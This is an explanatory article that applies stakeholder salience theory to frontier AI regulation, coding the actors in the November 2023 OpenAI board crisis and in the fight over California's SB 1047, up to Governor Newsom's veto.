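# Mapping adversarial and opposing stakeholders in frontier AI safety governance

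## Stakeholder salience theory and how it applies to rules for frontier AI

Stakeholder salience theory is a management theory about whose claims managers deal with first. Ronald Mitchell, Bradley Agle and Donna Wood published it in 1997. They proposed that a stakeholder's salience, meaning the priority managers give its claims, depends on three attributes that managers perceive in it: power, legitimacy and urgency. The management scholar R. Edward Freeman had defined a stakeholder in 1984 as any group or individual who can affect, or is affected by, the achievement of an organisation's objectives. By March 2019 the 1997 paper had more than 12,600 citations, according to *Taking stock of the stakeholder salience tradition* (Khurram, Pestre and Charreire Petit, 2019), and researchers had applied the theory to fisheries, ports, pension reform and government websites as well as ordinary companies.

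People who write rules for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, have a similar problem. A legislator who drafts a bill on the severe risks of these models hears from AI developers, investors, academics, campaigners and sometimes foreign governments, and has limited time for any of them. Some will work against the bill, which makes them its opponents whatever they think of AI safety in general. A company can support one safety bill and fight the next without contradicting itself. The legislator and the bill's other backers are its promoters.

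People who advise on managing stakeholders often claim that a measure fails when its promoters ignore the opposition. This is plausible, but testing it requires a way to establish who mattered, when, and whether the promoters noticed. Salience theory provides much of what such a test needs.

### The three attributes and the seven classes

Freeman's definition of a stakeholder covers almost everybody. Phillips and Reichart later asked what use a theory of stakeholder management would be if every living thing that can affect a firm had a claim on its managers. To narrow the range of stakeholders, Mitchell, Agle and Wood drew on more than 20 earlier studies and settled on three attributes.

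Power is the ability to get others to do what they would not otherwise do. The 1997 paper divides it into three types, following the sociologist Amitai Etzioni. Coercive power works through force or threats, and Khurram and colleagues also count litigation as coercive. Utilitarian power works through money and other resources that an actor can grant or withhold, and normative power works through symbols such as prestige and esteem. A company that sues a state over a new AI law uses coercive power in this broad sense. If it threatens to move its offices elsewhere, it uses utilitarian power. A Nobel laureate who signs an open letter has only normative power, which may still be considerable.

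Legitimacy is the general perception that an actor's conduct or claim is proper under shared norms. A claim is urgent only when delay is unacceptable to the actor (time sensitivity) and the claim matters a great deal to it (criticality).

Combining the three attributes gives seven classes. The examples in the table come from the 1997 paper, and most also appear in AtlanticOER's *Stakeholders*, a chapter of a business-ethics textbook from Saint Mary's University in Canada.

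| Class | Attributes perceived | Salience | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dormant | Power | Low | Dismissed employees who could still sue or speak out |
| Discretionary | Legitimacy | Low | A charity that receives company donations |
| Demanding | Urgency | Low | A lone protester outside headquarters |
| Dominant | Power, legitimacy | Moderate | Investors with seats on the board |
| Dependent | Legitimacy, urgency | Moderate | Residents after the Exxon Valdez oil spill |
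| Dangerous | Power, urgency | Moderate | Saboteurs, wildcat strikers |
| Definitive | Power, legitimacy, urgency | High | Shareholders of IBM and General Motors when the share price collapsed |

An actor with none of the attributes is not a stakeholder in this scheme. The central proposition is that an actor's salience rises with the number of attributes managers perceive it to have. This gives only a rough order, because three classes share the middle rank and the proposition does not predict whether a manager will attend to a dominant actor before a dependent one.

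Mitchell, Agle and Wood argued, for three reasons, that the classes are temporary. First, an actor can gain or lose power, legitimacy or urgency. Second, these attributes are socially constructed, so they depend on the perceptions of the people involved, and two managers can disagree about the same group. Third, an actor may not know it has an attribute, or may know and choose not to use it. For example, a trade association that could defeat a bill but has not yet read it has power it is not thinking about.

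"Toward a Theory of Stakeholder Identification and Salience" uses the African National Congress (ANC), which fought apartheid in South Africa, to show how a stakeholder can move between classes. In the paper's account, the ANC began as a demanding stakeholder, with an urgent claim but neither power nor legitimacy in the eyes of the country's rulers. It became dangerous when it took up coercive force, but force alone did not make it definitive. Support from abroad then gave it legitimacy, which made it a dependent stakeholder, and it became definitive when it won power through elections. Legitimacy here clearly means legitimacy in the eyes of those in charge, since many people would have accepted the ANC's claim from the beginning.

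Mitchell, Agle and Wood's "dangerous" class covers actors who press urgent claims by illegitimate means, such as sabotage or terrorism. They wrote that they would identify these actors without acknowledging them. In practice, this means managers should know who the actors are so they can prepare for them, without treating their conduct as acceptable.

Salience theory uses "dangerous" more narrowly than everyday speech does, for stakeholders with power and urgency but no legitimacy. Lobbying, suing, buying campaign advertisements and publishing angry essays are normally legitimate in a democracy, so an AI company that does all of these against a safety bill is a definitive stakeholder. The dangerous class would fit somebody who threatens a legislator with violence, or an official who takes bribes to block a rule. Most opponents of AI rules do not belong in that class, and a promoter who puts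 them there is mistaking disagreement for misconduct.

### How the theory has fared

*Who matters to CEOs?* (Agle, Mitchell and Sonnenfeld, 1999) is the best-known test of the theory, which Agle and Mitchell had helped develop. It surveyed the chief executives of 80 large US firms, who rated five groups (shareholders, employees, customers, government and communities) on the three attributes and on salience. The results strongly supported the link between the attributes and salience, and urgency was among the best predictors. The survey also measured seven of the executives' personal values, both self-regarding and other-regarding, but these did not alter the link.

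This is good evidence that the attributes correlate with attention in chief executives' perceptions, but weaker evidence that they cause it. The same person supplied both sets of ratings, and someone who already thinks a group is important will tend to rate it as powerful too. Also, none of the five groups exists to defeat the firm's aims. Burton and Goldsby (2005), in *Stakeholder Salience and Corporate Performance*, repeated essentially the same study with managers of small businesses, and their results partly matched the original.

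The later literature is large and mostly supports the theory. Khurram and colleagues searched for work on stakeholder salience, got more than 700 hits, and kept 57 articles that tested or developed the 1997 framework. Thirteen of these tested the central proposition at a single point in time and broadly supported it, but they disagreed on which attribute matters most. Agle and his co-authors put urgency first. Parent and Deephouse, who compared cases through interviews and archives in 2007, ranked power first, then urgency, then legitimacy, and found that utilitarian power had the largest effect. Khurram and colleagues suspect that the answer depends on the kind of organisation. If they are right, a ranking found in corporate boardrooms can't be assumed to hold in a state legislature, so counting a stakeholder's attributes is more transferable than weighting them.

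The evidence is weakest on how salience changes over time. Khurram and colleagues list 14 studies that take a dynamic view. In one, IHC-Caland, a company with operations in Burma, already saw Dutch financial institutions as powerful and legitimate. The institutions acquired urgency when non-governmental organisations pressed them to act, and so became definitive stakeholders. But Khurram and colleagues found only one study, written by two of them, that tested statistically whether salience follows the attributes as they change, and they concede that it consists of a series of snapshots. The same limitation applies to any map of AI politics that compares an actor at two dates, which can show that a change happened but usually not how.

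Neville, Bell and Whitwell raised three objections to the theory in 2011, the first being that urgency does not help to identify stakeholders. In their view, power and legitimacy identify stakeholders, and a claimant with only urgency has no standing. Other critics go further and treat urgency as willingness to use power, which would make it part of power. Khurram and colleagues disagree and would keep urgency. Legislative deadlines are a practical reason to side with them. An opponent who could act but has no reason to hurry may do nothing until a bill's committee deadlines or last day for signature have passed.

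Their second objection concerned legitimacy. An actor can seem legitimate because it is useful (pragmatic legitimacy), because people take it for granted (cognitive legitimacy) or because people think it is in the right (moral legitimacy). Neville and his co-authors wanted to keep only the moral kind and apply it mainly to the claim. They argued that usefulness is the ability to grant or withhold resources, so coding it as legitimacy counts utilitarian power twice. This seems right, and it matters for AI, where a large developer's importance to a state's economy can easily be mistaken for legitimacy. Khurram and colleagues accept most of the argument but would still count a reputation for honesty and good sense, which is not a form of exchange.

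The third objection was that the attributes come in degrees, while the seven classes treat them as present or absent. Nobody seriously disputes this, and Mitchell, Agle and Wood described the attributes as variables. The yes-or-no version is a simplification that makes the classes possible.

In a related refinement, Santana (2012), discussed by Khurram and colleagues, distinguished the legitimacy of an actor, its claim and its behaviour. Oil and coal companies that cast doubt on global warming are a standard example of lawful businesses making a questionable claim. Similarly, an AI investor might be a respectable firm with a reasonable worry about compliance costs and still spread a false account of what a bill requires, a mix that a single yes-or-no judgement of legitimacy would hide.

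If salience depends on perception, managers can misjudge it by perceiving too little or too much of an attribute. In their 2019 review, Khurram and colleagues describe two psychological mechanisms that could cause this. In categorical perception, people see the members of a category as more alike than they are. A promoter who groups all opponents together as "the tech industry" may miss that a start-up founder and a chip manufacturer want different things. In perceptual expectancy, people interpret an ambiguous situation so that they see what they hope to see. Limited time and attention make both worse. The review found very little empirical work on misperception, so these are closer to reasonable conjectures about managers than to established findings. *Stakeholder Identification And Salience After 20 Years*, a retrospective on the 1997 paper, also treats how managers identify stakeholders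 as a continuing challenge.

### What has to change for AI policy

The theory centres on a manager, who runs a lasting organisation, whereas a promoter has a temporary coalition and a single measure, which they usually cannot enact alone. California's SB 1047, for example, passed the legislature in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. An opponent who looks minor to a bill's author may look very important to the governor, whose perception is decisive. Khurram and colleagues report a similar concern about firms, where several people share a decision and a stakeholder's salience to one manager is only part of what matters. A sensible map would take the promoter's point of view and include as actors everyone who can stop the measure.

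Public bodies also have obligations that firms lack. Bryson, in *What to do when stakeholders matter*, urges public and non-profit organisations to count a broader range of people as stakeholders, including the nominally powerless, because democracy and social justice require taking their interests into account. A hobbyist who fine-tunes small models at home, for example, may have no influence over an AI bill. Salience theory predicts that such a person will get little attention, but they may still be entitled to a hearing.

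The larger gap is that a bill's promoter can use an actor's salience class to estimate how much attention the actor is likely to get, but not whether it will support or oppose the bill. The bill's most valuable ally and its most determined enemy can both be definitive stakeholders.

An older framework fills this gap. In 1991 Savage, Nix, Whitehead and Blair proposed a grid with two axes: an actor's potential to threaten the organisation, and its potential to cooperate with it. In the summary by AtlanticOER, each of the four cells comes with a strategy. Supportive stakeholders are low in threat and high in cooperation, and managers should involve them. Marginal stakeholders are low in both, and managers should monitor them. Non-supportive stakeholders are high in threat and low in cooperation, and managers should defend against them. "Mixed blessing" stakeholders are high in both, and managers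 should collaborate with them. The textbook recommends using the two models together, with the salience model for priorities and the grid for strategy. (It also calls non-supportive stakeholders "dangerous", with trade unions and the media as examples. This is a looser use of the word than the one in the salience model, and the two should stay apart.)

Many opponents of AI rules look like mixed blessings. A large developer can pay for a campaign against a bill, but it also has most of the technical knowledge that the bill's drafters need. A promoter who treats such a company as non-supportive may miss an available deal, while one who treats an immovable opponent as a mixed blessing may weaken the bill and gain no support in return. The two are often hard to tell apart beforehand, because an opponent who intends to negotiate has good reason to sound immovable.

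Stakeholder salience, the priority that a decision-maker gives to one actor's claim, can also be confused with "issue salience", which political scientists use for how much the public cares about a subject. When hardly any voters have heard of a bill, its issue salience is near zero, but a single company's lobbyist may be the most salient stakeholder to the legislators considering it. The two can also affect each other. Khurram and colleagues note, for example, that press coverage can make a claim urgent overnight. Whether business does better or worse when the public is watching is a separate question that bears mainly on campaign money.

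### A coding procedure

With these changes, anyone can code a regulatory fight in six steps.

1. Name the measure, the promoter and the date. "AI regulation" is too vague, because actors take positions on particular texts. The date matters just as much, since an amendment can turn an opponent neutral within a week.

2. List the actors. Include those who have said nothing yet but could act, and those who can block the measure. Split any group whose members want different things, and treat a coalition as one actor only where it really acts as one.

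3. Record each actor's position on the measure, using its own words where possible. Support and opposition are too coarse. Many organisations oppose a bill "unless amended", and that phrase is evidence of some potential to cooperate. Then place the actor on the threat and cooperation grid.

4. Code power, legitimacy and urgency, with a piece of evidence for each. Spending, votes, control of computing resources and a right to sue are evidence of power. For legitimacy, look separately at the actor, its claim and its conduct. Deadlines and the size of the expected loss are evidence of urgency. Note how strong each attribute is, even though the class needs a yes or a no.

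5. Record how the promoter treated the actor, from letters, amendments, meetings, testimony and later interviews.

6. Repeat at a later date and compare.

In the fourth step, a coder who concludes that a bill's opponents must have been powerful because the bill died makes the theory true by definition. Evidence for an attribute should therefore date from before the outcome, or at least concern facts that somebody could have known by then. It also helps to keep two records for each actor, one for what the promoter perceived and one for what the available evidence indicated. Without comparing them, the coder can't identify mistaken perceptions. Strictly speaking, attributes have no "true" value in a theory that treats them as socially constructed, but facts such as a company's budget or a governor's veto are concrete enough to check perceptions against.

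For the fifth step, this reference uses five treatments of its own. They do not come from the salience literature.

An opponent is *overlooked* if the promoter did not count it as an actor. It is *underrated* if the promoter knew about it but perceived less power, legitimacy or urgency than the evidence supported. It is *heard and refused* if the promoter understood its claim and the claim's strength but decided not to give way. It is *bargained with* if the promoter offered to change the measure, or offered something else of value, in exchange for support or silence. It is *excluded but watched* if the promoter deliberately kept it out of the discussions and prepared for what it might do. This last treatment is close to the 1997 advice on dangerous stakeholders, though a promoter can also apply it to a legitimate opponent.

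Promoters of a measure ignore an opponent only when they overlook or underrate it, not when they hear its objections and refuse them. The distinction matters because losing sides often complain that nobody listened to them when somebody listened and said no. If measures tend to fail after promoters overlook or underrate opponents, and tend to survive after promoters hear and refuse them, that supports the claim that ignoring opponents makes measures fail. If measures fail about as often after careful bargaining, the cause probably lies elsewhere, perhaps in the opponents' power.

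### A worked example: the OpenAI board in November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Five days later Altman was returning and most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him were leaving. The episode is a useful first example because the board of OpenAI's non-profit parent was supposed to be a check on a frontier AI company, and because it was over in less than a week. It was not a dispute over a law, however, and a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which OpenAI summarised in March 2024, found that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety.

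The measure is Altman's removal, and its promoters are the directors Ilya Sutskever, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. The other actors who matter most are OpenAI's staff of about 770 and Microsoft, which had reportedly committed around $13 billion to the company and supplied its computing power.

| Actor and date | Power | Legitimacy | Urgency | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff, 16 November | Yes: the company could not run without them | Yes | No: they did not know | Dominant |
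| Staff, 20 November | Yes: a credible threat to leave together | Yes | Yes | Definitive |
| Microsoft, 16 November | Yes: money and computing, but no board seat | Yes | No: it did not know | Dominant |
| Microsoft, 20 November | Yes: also a job offer to Altman and the staff | Yes | Yes | Definitive |

Microsoft learned of the dismissal only shortly before the public did. By Monday 20 November its chief executive, Satya Nadella, had announced that Altman would join Microsoft to lead a new research group. The same day, OpenAI employees published a letter threatening to follow Altman there unless the board reinstated him and resigned. More than 700 eventually signed, including Sutskever. Late on 21 November, OpenAI announced an agreement for Altman to return under a new board. D'Angelo was the only one of the four to remain on it.

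The staff and Microsoft both had power and legitimacy before the dismissal. Over the weekend they chiefly gained urgency, which is some evidence against dropping urgency from the theory. The staff also gained power, because Microsoft's offer let them resign without giving up their careers or their work together. Khurram and colleagues describe the same process in campaign groups that gain power through stronger supporters. Coding the staff and Microsoft separately would miss how much each one's threat depended on the other.

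OpenAI's board appears to have underrated the staff as stakeholders, misjudging the urgency of their claim more than their power. In an October 2025 deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, Sutskever said that he had not expected employees to cheer but had not expected them to feel strongly either way. He also called the process rushed and attributed this to the board's inexperience. WilmerHale had already concluded that the board did not anticipate that its decision would destabilise the company. This evidence makes it less likely that the board weighed the staff's anger and went ahead anyway. Sutskever was speaking for himself, two years later and during litigation, so his answer may not hold for the other three directors. The evidence on Microsoft is thinner, but WilmerHale's finding suggests that the board underrated it too.

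In Altman's case, by contrast, the directors judged his power accurately and kept him out on purpose. Toner said in a May 2024 podcast interview that they told almost nobody in advance because they expected him to do everything possible to stop them. Their approach comes close to "excluded but watched", except that they seem to have prepared very little for what he would do next.

Consulting the staff or Microsoft might not have saved the decision. Warning either would probably have meant warning Altman, and the vote might then never have taken place. But the board could have secretly prepared a detailed explanation for employees and had it ready on the Friday afternoon. Instead, it told them very little, and over the weekend they heard mostly from Altman's side.

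## California's SB 1047 and its veto in 2024

SB 1047 was a California bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to test them for catastrophic risks and take reasonable care to prevent disasters. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced it in February 2024. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action, and Encode Justice, a youth group that campaigns on AI, co-sponsored the bill, which in California means they helped shape and promote it. Both houses passed it in late August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

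Unlike OpenAI's directors, who had acted in secret over a few days, Wiener and the sponsors worked in public for nearly eight months. Their opponents wrote long letters about what they disliked, which makes it possible to compare what many of them asked for with what they got.

### What the bill required

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to "covered models". Until 2027, these were models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices. Fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on new data) created a new covered model if it took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. No model known in mid-2024 was large enough to be covered. The most advanced had used roughly a tenth of the 10^26 threshold, according to a June analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy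 and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024).

The bill would have required developers to take several steps before training a covered model. They had to secure it against theft and misuse, build the capability to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol explaining how they would test for "critical harms". These were mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from acts by a model under little human supervision that would be crimes if a person committed them; and other harms of similar gravity. Before release, developers had to assess the model and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. They could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

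The bill would have held developers to a general standard of reasonable care, which courts already apply in negligence cases. From January 2026, an outside auditor would have checked each developer's compliance every year. Developers would also have had to publish redacted versions of their safety protocols, report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours, and leave employees free to report dangers.

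The attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30 per cent for later violations. For a model that just met the threshold, those limits were $10 million and $30 million. The penalties applied only if a violation had caused injury, death, theft or damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, but the attorney general could ask a court for an injunction before any harm occurred.

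The bill's duties were an awkward fit for open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. The shutdown duty covered only models and copies that the developer controlled, so a downloaded model would not have needed a remote off switch. But the duty of reasonable care also covered "derivatives", which included copies and small fine-tunes made by strangers, so a company would have had to consider how others might modify its model before releasing the weights.

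The committee's staff doubted that a developer could do this. Leaked figures suggested that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens (short pieces of text), while OpenAI said that a model's behaviour could start to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens. That is about one 65-millionth of the training data. But under the bill, responsibility passed to the person doing the fine-tuning only when it used 3 × 10^25 operations, 30 per cent of the minimum for a covered model. The committee responded by letting regulators change the threshold from 2027.

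The final text may also contain a drafting error on this point. Read literally, it counts a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, which would exclude cheaper fine-tunes. Supporters did not read it that way. *Guide to SB 1047*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, treated every fine-tune below the computing threshold as a derivative.

### From introduction to the governor's desk

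An early text, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act*, was stricter. It asked developers to determine, before training began, whether they could reasonably exclude the possibility that a model would have hazardous capabilities. The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) was already opposing the bill in April, arguing that AI safety was a matter for the federal government. Its opposition seems to have swayed few senators, and the Senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 on 21 May (LegiScan, *Votes*, 2024).

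The Assembly's privacy committee approved SB 1047 8–0 on 18 June. By then, 19 organisations had registered outright opposition, nearly all of them trade associations. The list included no frontier developers, venture capital firms or university researchers.

Most of the bill's best-known opponents went public over the next ten weeks. The Assembly's judiciary committee passed the bill 9–1 on 2 July. The Assembly's appropriations committee passed it on 15 August, as Platformer's *California's controversial AI bill is on the verge of becoming law* reported, and made the largest set of amendments. According to the legislature's record, the Assembly approved the bill 48–16 on 28 August, and the Senate accepted the amended version 30–9 the next day. Press counts differ, probably because California legislators can add their votes after the roll call.

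Opposition in the Senate had grown from one vote to nine. More importantly, overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, or 54 votes in the Assembly, and the bill had 48 there, so Newsom's decision was effectively final.

### The opponents and their best arguments

The spring version of the bill let developers exempt a model from most duties if they could show, before training it, that it would not be hazardous. The Chamber of Commerce objected that developers cannot test a model that does not exist yet, an argument that was hard to answer. It also argued that the state should regulate high-risk uses of AI and not the technology itself, and this became the most durable objection to the bill.

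Start-up investors joined the opposition in June. Y Combinator, which funds and trains new companies, published a letter that more than 130 founders signed, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024). In GZERO Media's summary, Y Combinator wanted liability to fall on people who abuse AI tools, called the size threshold arbitrary, and described the shutdown requirement as a de facto ban on open-source development. Pluribus News reported that Anjney Midha, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, warned on a podcast the same month about the precedent the bill would set.

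The large developers were less vocal. A judiciary committee analysis listed Google as opposed unless amended, Meta as having "concerns" and IBM as opposed, according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. The other big developers belonged to trade groups that opposed the bill, although membership does not prove agreement. Meta had a particular reason to worry about derivatives because it released the weights of its Llama models. OpenAI came out against the bill in August, arguing mainly that rules for frontier AI should be federal.

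Andreessen Horowitz (2024), which held investments in nearly 100 AI companies, set out the fullest case against the bill in a letter to Wiener on 2 August. Its best argument was against a requirement, then in the bill, that a senior officer certify under penalty of perjury how much harm a model might cause and how far the safety protocol might fall short. The firm argued that officers who had to swear to such forecasts would list every conceivable disaster, which would make the certificates useless and leave start-ups paying expensive lawyers to write them. It also noted that the fine-tuning clause had no minimum cost, and that rivals might obtain confidential safety documents through a public records request.

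Other parts of the letter were wrong. The firm wrote that anyone who modified a covered model in any way would be subject to the law, but the bill defined a developer as someone whose training or fine-tuning exceeded the thresholds. The firm also cited three existing models that had passed 3 × 10^25 operations as evidence that the fine-tuning clause would soon cover many start-ups. Those models had used that much computing for their entire training, whereas the clause counted only computing used to modify a model already covered. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) lists the meaning of perjury, the shutdown requirement and the range of developers covered as points that opponents misdescribed. Andreessen Horowitz illustrates why a coder should judge the legitimacy of an actor, its claim and its conduct separately.

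Four days later Fei-Fei Li (2024), a Stanford computer scientist, argued in Fortune that the bill was well meant but would damage American AI. Her strongest argument was that academic researchers cannot afford to train frontier models, so they depend on companies that release theirs, and a company that faces liability for other people's modifications may stop releasing its models. Academia, she wrote, "cannot advance without collaboration and access to model data", a line that Reason's *California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill* quoted. Andrew Ng, also of Stanford, added that researchers who lose access to open models will find fewer faults in them, which would make AI less safe.

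Li's objection to the "kill switch" was weaker. The scientist Gary Marcus replied in *Dear Fei-Fei* that the requirement did not apply to open models once they had left the developer's control. The June text already limited it to copies that the developer controlled, though the final version said so more clearly. Critics also objected, including in an opinion piece in The Guardian, that Li had not mentioned Andreessen Horowitz's investment in her start-up. The investment is a reason to check her claims, but it doesn't weaken the argument about universities.

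On 15 August, eight California Democrats in the House of Representatives asked Newsom to veto the bill if it reached him. They called methods for managing AI risks "still in their infancy" and said the bill neglected existing harms such as deepfakes, according to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024). Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, then criticized the bill as well-intentioned but ill-informed. San Francisco's mayor, London Breed, a longtime ally of Wiener, asked for more work on it.

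In a letter to the Speaker of the Assembly, two of the eight, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), argued that the bill would tie legal duties to standards and tests that scientists had not yet developed. They added that a California law could not stop somebody in another state from publishing a dangerous derivative online, so controls on the physical materials for weapons would protect people better. Their argument is serious and doesn't assume that the risks are imaginary.

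The last group published little about its position. Ron Conway, a San Francisco investor who had supported both Newsom and Wiener, opposed the bill, according to a news report that meetrajeshwar (2024) reposted as *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort*. Opponents also hired prominent lobbying firms, including some whose principals had ties to Newsom. Conway seems to have published no letter or article on the bill, so his best argument is unknown.

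The table codes the opponents at the first Senate vote and again when the bill reached Newsom. The last column uses the five treatments from the coding procedure.

| Opponent | Main source of power | 21 May | End of August | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chamber of Commerce and trade groups | Lobbying in Sacramento | Definitive | Definitive | Heard and refused on the main point |
| Y Combinator, Andreessen Horowitz | Money, lobbyists, networks of founders | Dominant | Definitive | Heard and refused on the main point |
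| Google, Meta, OpenAI | Money, jobs, technical knowledge | Dominant | Definitive | Heard and refused on the main point |
| Li and other academics | Prestige | Dominant | Definitive | Heard, but Li's influence probably underrated |
| Pelosi, Lofgren and other House members | Standing in the governor's party | Dominant | Definitive | Underrated |
| Conway | Long relationship with Newsom | Dominant | Definitive | Probably underrated |

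By the end of August every opponent in the table was definitive, so the classes cannot be used to tell which of them mattered most. As with Microsoft and OpenAI's staff, most of these opponents already had power and legitimacy and then gained urgency. They gained it over the summer because a bill that had seemed remote was about to pass.

### What the amendments changed

Wiener told KQED's *California Blinks* that he had personally met with Andreessen Horowitz, several of the Stanford critics and the large technology companies. The bill changed a great deal between February and August.

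| Objection | Final text | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Developers cannot judge a model before training it | No exemption to claim in advance; every covered developer tests its models | Met, but not as the Chamber wanted |
| The shutdown duty would reach open models | Only models and copies that the developer controls | Met |
| Officers could face perjury charges over forecasts | An ordinary signed statement | Met |
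| The fine-tuning clause had no minimum cost | A $10 million minimum | Met |
| Rivals could obtain safety documents | Exemption from public records requests | Met |
| "Reasonable assurance" of safety was an unfamiliar standard | "Reasonable care" | Mostly met |
| The state could penalise developers before any harm | Large penalties only after harm or an imminent threat | Mostly met |
| A new regulator would have too much discretion | No Frontier Model Division, but a nine-member board and adjustable thresholds | Partly met |
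| Developers would answer for other people's modifications | Reasonable care still covers derivatives | Left |
| The state should regulate uses, not models | No change | Left |
| Frontier AI is a federal matter | The bill yields only where federal law preempts it | Left |
| Accepted safety standards do not exist yet | Developers must consider official guidance and industry practice | Left |

Some changes went against the opponents. In June the privacy committee amended the bill to require outside audits from 2028, and the final version moved the date up to 2026.

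Some opponents accepted that the concessions were real. Lofgren and Eshoo wrote that Wiener had made great improvements. NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), a coalition letter, acknowledged amendments "in good faith" but said they could not cure the bill's fundamental problem of regulating the development of models instead of their misuse. Stanford law professor Mark Lemley said in the law school's *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?* that compliance would still be a significant burden for companies that release open models.

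In the amendments, the bill's promoters gave up a good deal of enforcement power and won over one developer, Anthropic. Anthropic had said in July that it could not support the bill without changes. It got many of the changes it wanted, including the limit on penalties before harm, and ended up on the bill's side. This is the clearest case of bargaining in the fight over the bill. Google had also asked for amendments, but it stayed opposed.

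### Two polls

Both sides used polls to claim public support. Astral Codex Ten, a blog that relayed the views of anonymous supporters, gives a partisan but useful account of them. It mockingly paraphrased the question in the opponents' poll as asking whether people wanted a horrible bill that would devastate innovation by creating a giant bureaucracy. People from both sides then agreed on a neutral wording, and Californians who were asked that question favoured the bill by 62 per cent to 25.

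The second poll is better evidence because opponents helped write the question. But very few people can have known the details of SB 1047, so most respondents were reacting to a description they had just read. Support of that kind is weak, so Newsom had little reason to expect voters to punish a veto, while the bill's opponents would certainly remember if he signed it.

### Why Newsom vetoed it

Newsom (2024) gave two main reasons for the veto in *SB 1047 Veto Message*. First, he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. Smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, he wrote, so the law could give the public a false sense of security. Second, he objected that the bill would apply strict rules to a large system even when it performed basic functions, without considering whether the system worked in a high-risk setting or handled sensitive data.

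Newsom also rejected two of the opponents' arguments. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and he wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing. OpenAI and Lofgren had argued for federal rules instead.

Supporters found the veto message's first reason hard to believe. The $100 million threshold was meant to reassure start-ups, and opponents had complained for months that it might cover too many of them. Astral Codex Ten claimed that nobody had opposed the bill for regulating too few models. That seems close to the truth, but the second reason repeats an objection that the Chamber of Commerce, Ng and NetChoice had made throughout, and that the amendments had not addressed. The message is therefore at least partly consistent with a sincere disagreement about the bill's design.

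Scott Kohler and Ian Klaus of the Carnegie Endowment, a policy institute, put more weight on the bill's early flaws. In *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance* (2024), they argue that SB 1047 attracted so much hostility partly because its first version contained perjury penalties and unfamiliar legal language that could have affected open models. This can explain why opposition formed, but it explains the veto less well, since the worst of those provisions had been removed by August.

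Others blamed donors for the veto. Transformer's opinion piece *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires* pointed to Conway's closeness to Newsom and Pelosi, and to Andreessen Horowitz's hiring of Jason Kinney, a Newsom confidant, as a lobbyist. Astral Codex Ten added that Conway gave $200,000 to the 2021 campaign against Newsom's recall and helped rally technology companies to support that campaign. These ties show that opponents had unusually good access, but nobody has published evidence of what Conway told Newsom or what effect it had. Newsom came closest to supporting this explanation a few days before the veto, when he said that with a bill like this "it depends on who the last person on the call was", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024).

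National ambition is a weaker explanation for the veto. Newsom was widely thought to want the presidency, and a candidate needs money from Silicon Valley, but Kamala Harris was the Democratic nominee that autumn, so any campaign of his was years away. Thad Kousser, a political scientist at the University of California San Diego, offered KQED both this explanation and a simpler one, that officials who cannot judge a technical dispute and hear many people in the industry predict damage may decide that wrongly vetoing a bill is safer than wrongly signing it.

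Concern that the bill would harm open models probably contributed too. The veto message does not mention open models, but at a technology conference on 17 September Newsom had spoken of the bill's possible chilling effect on the open-source community. Li and her allies had been making that argument since the summer. These explanations are compatible. Most likely, Newsom was unsure, most of the people he trusted opposed the bill, and the objection that the amendments had not addressed gave him a respectable reason to agree with them.

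### Did the promoters ignore their opponents?

State Senator Scott Wiener, who introduced SB 1047, met his fiercest critics, answered Andreessen Horowitz in writing and accepted changes that several opponents had asked for. He seems to have understood the requests he refused. Regulating only the uses of AI would have changed the bill's purpose, which was to make developers responsible for dangerous capabilities before anyone misused them.

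There is better evidence that the promoters underrated some opponents. Wiener admitted in an interview that he "did not appreciate how toxic the division is" within the AI world. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice told Fortune (2024) in July that he had not expected so large a counter-offensive. In August, he called the House Democrats' intervention surprising in *Setting the Record Straight*, an open reply to them. This remark is weaker evidence than the one in July, because an open letter is partly a performance and "surprising" can simply be a polite word for "outrageous".

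The House members had no vote in Sacramento, but their opposition still mattered. Their letter and Pelosi's statement both cited Li's article, so an argument that began with one professor reached the governor with the support of senior figures in his own party. The bill's promoters also had prestigious allies. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most cited researchers in AI, had called the bill the "bare minimum" for effective regulation in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024). Elon Musk and a large group of Hollywood actors also backed it, but few of these allies had helped Newsom keep his job.

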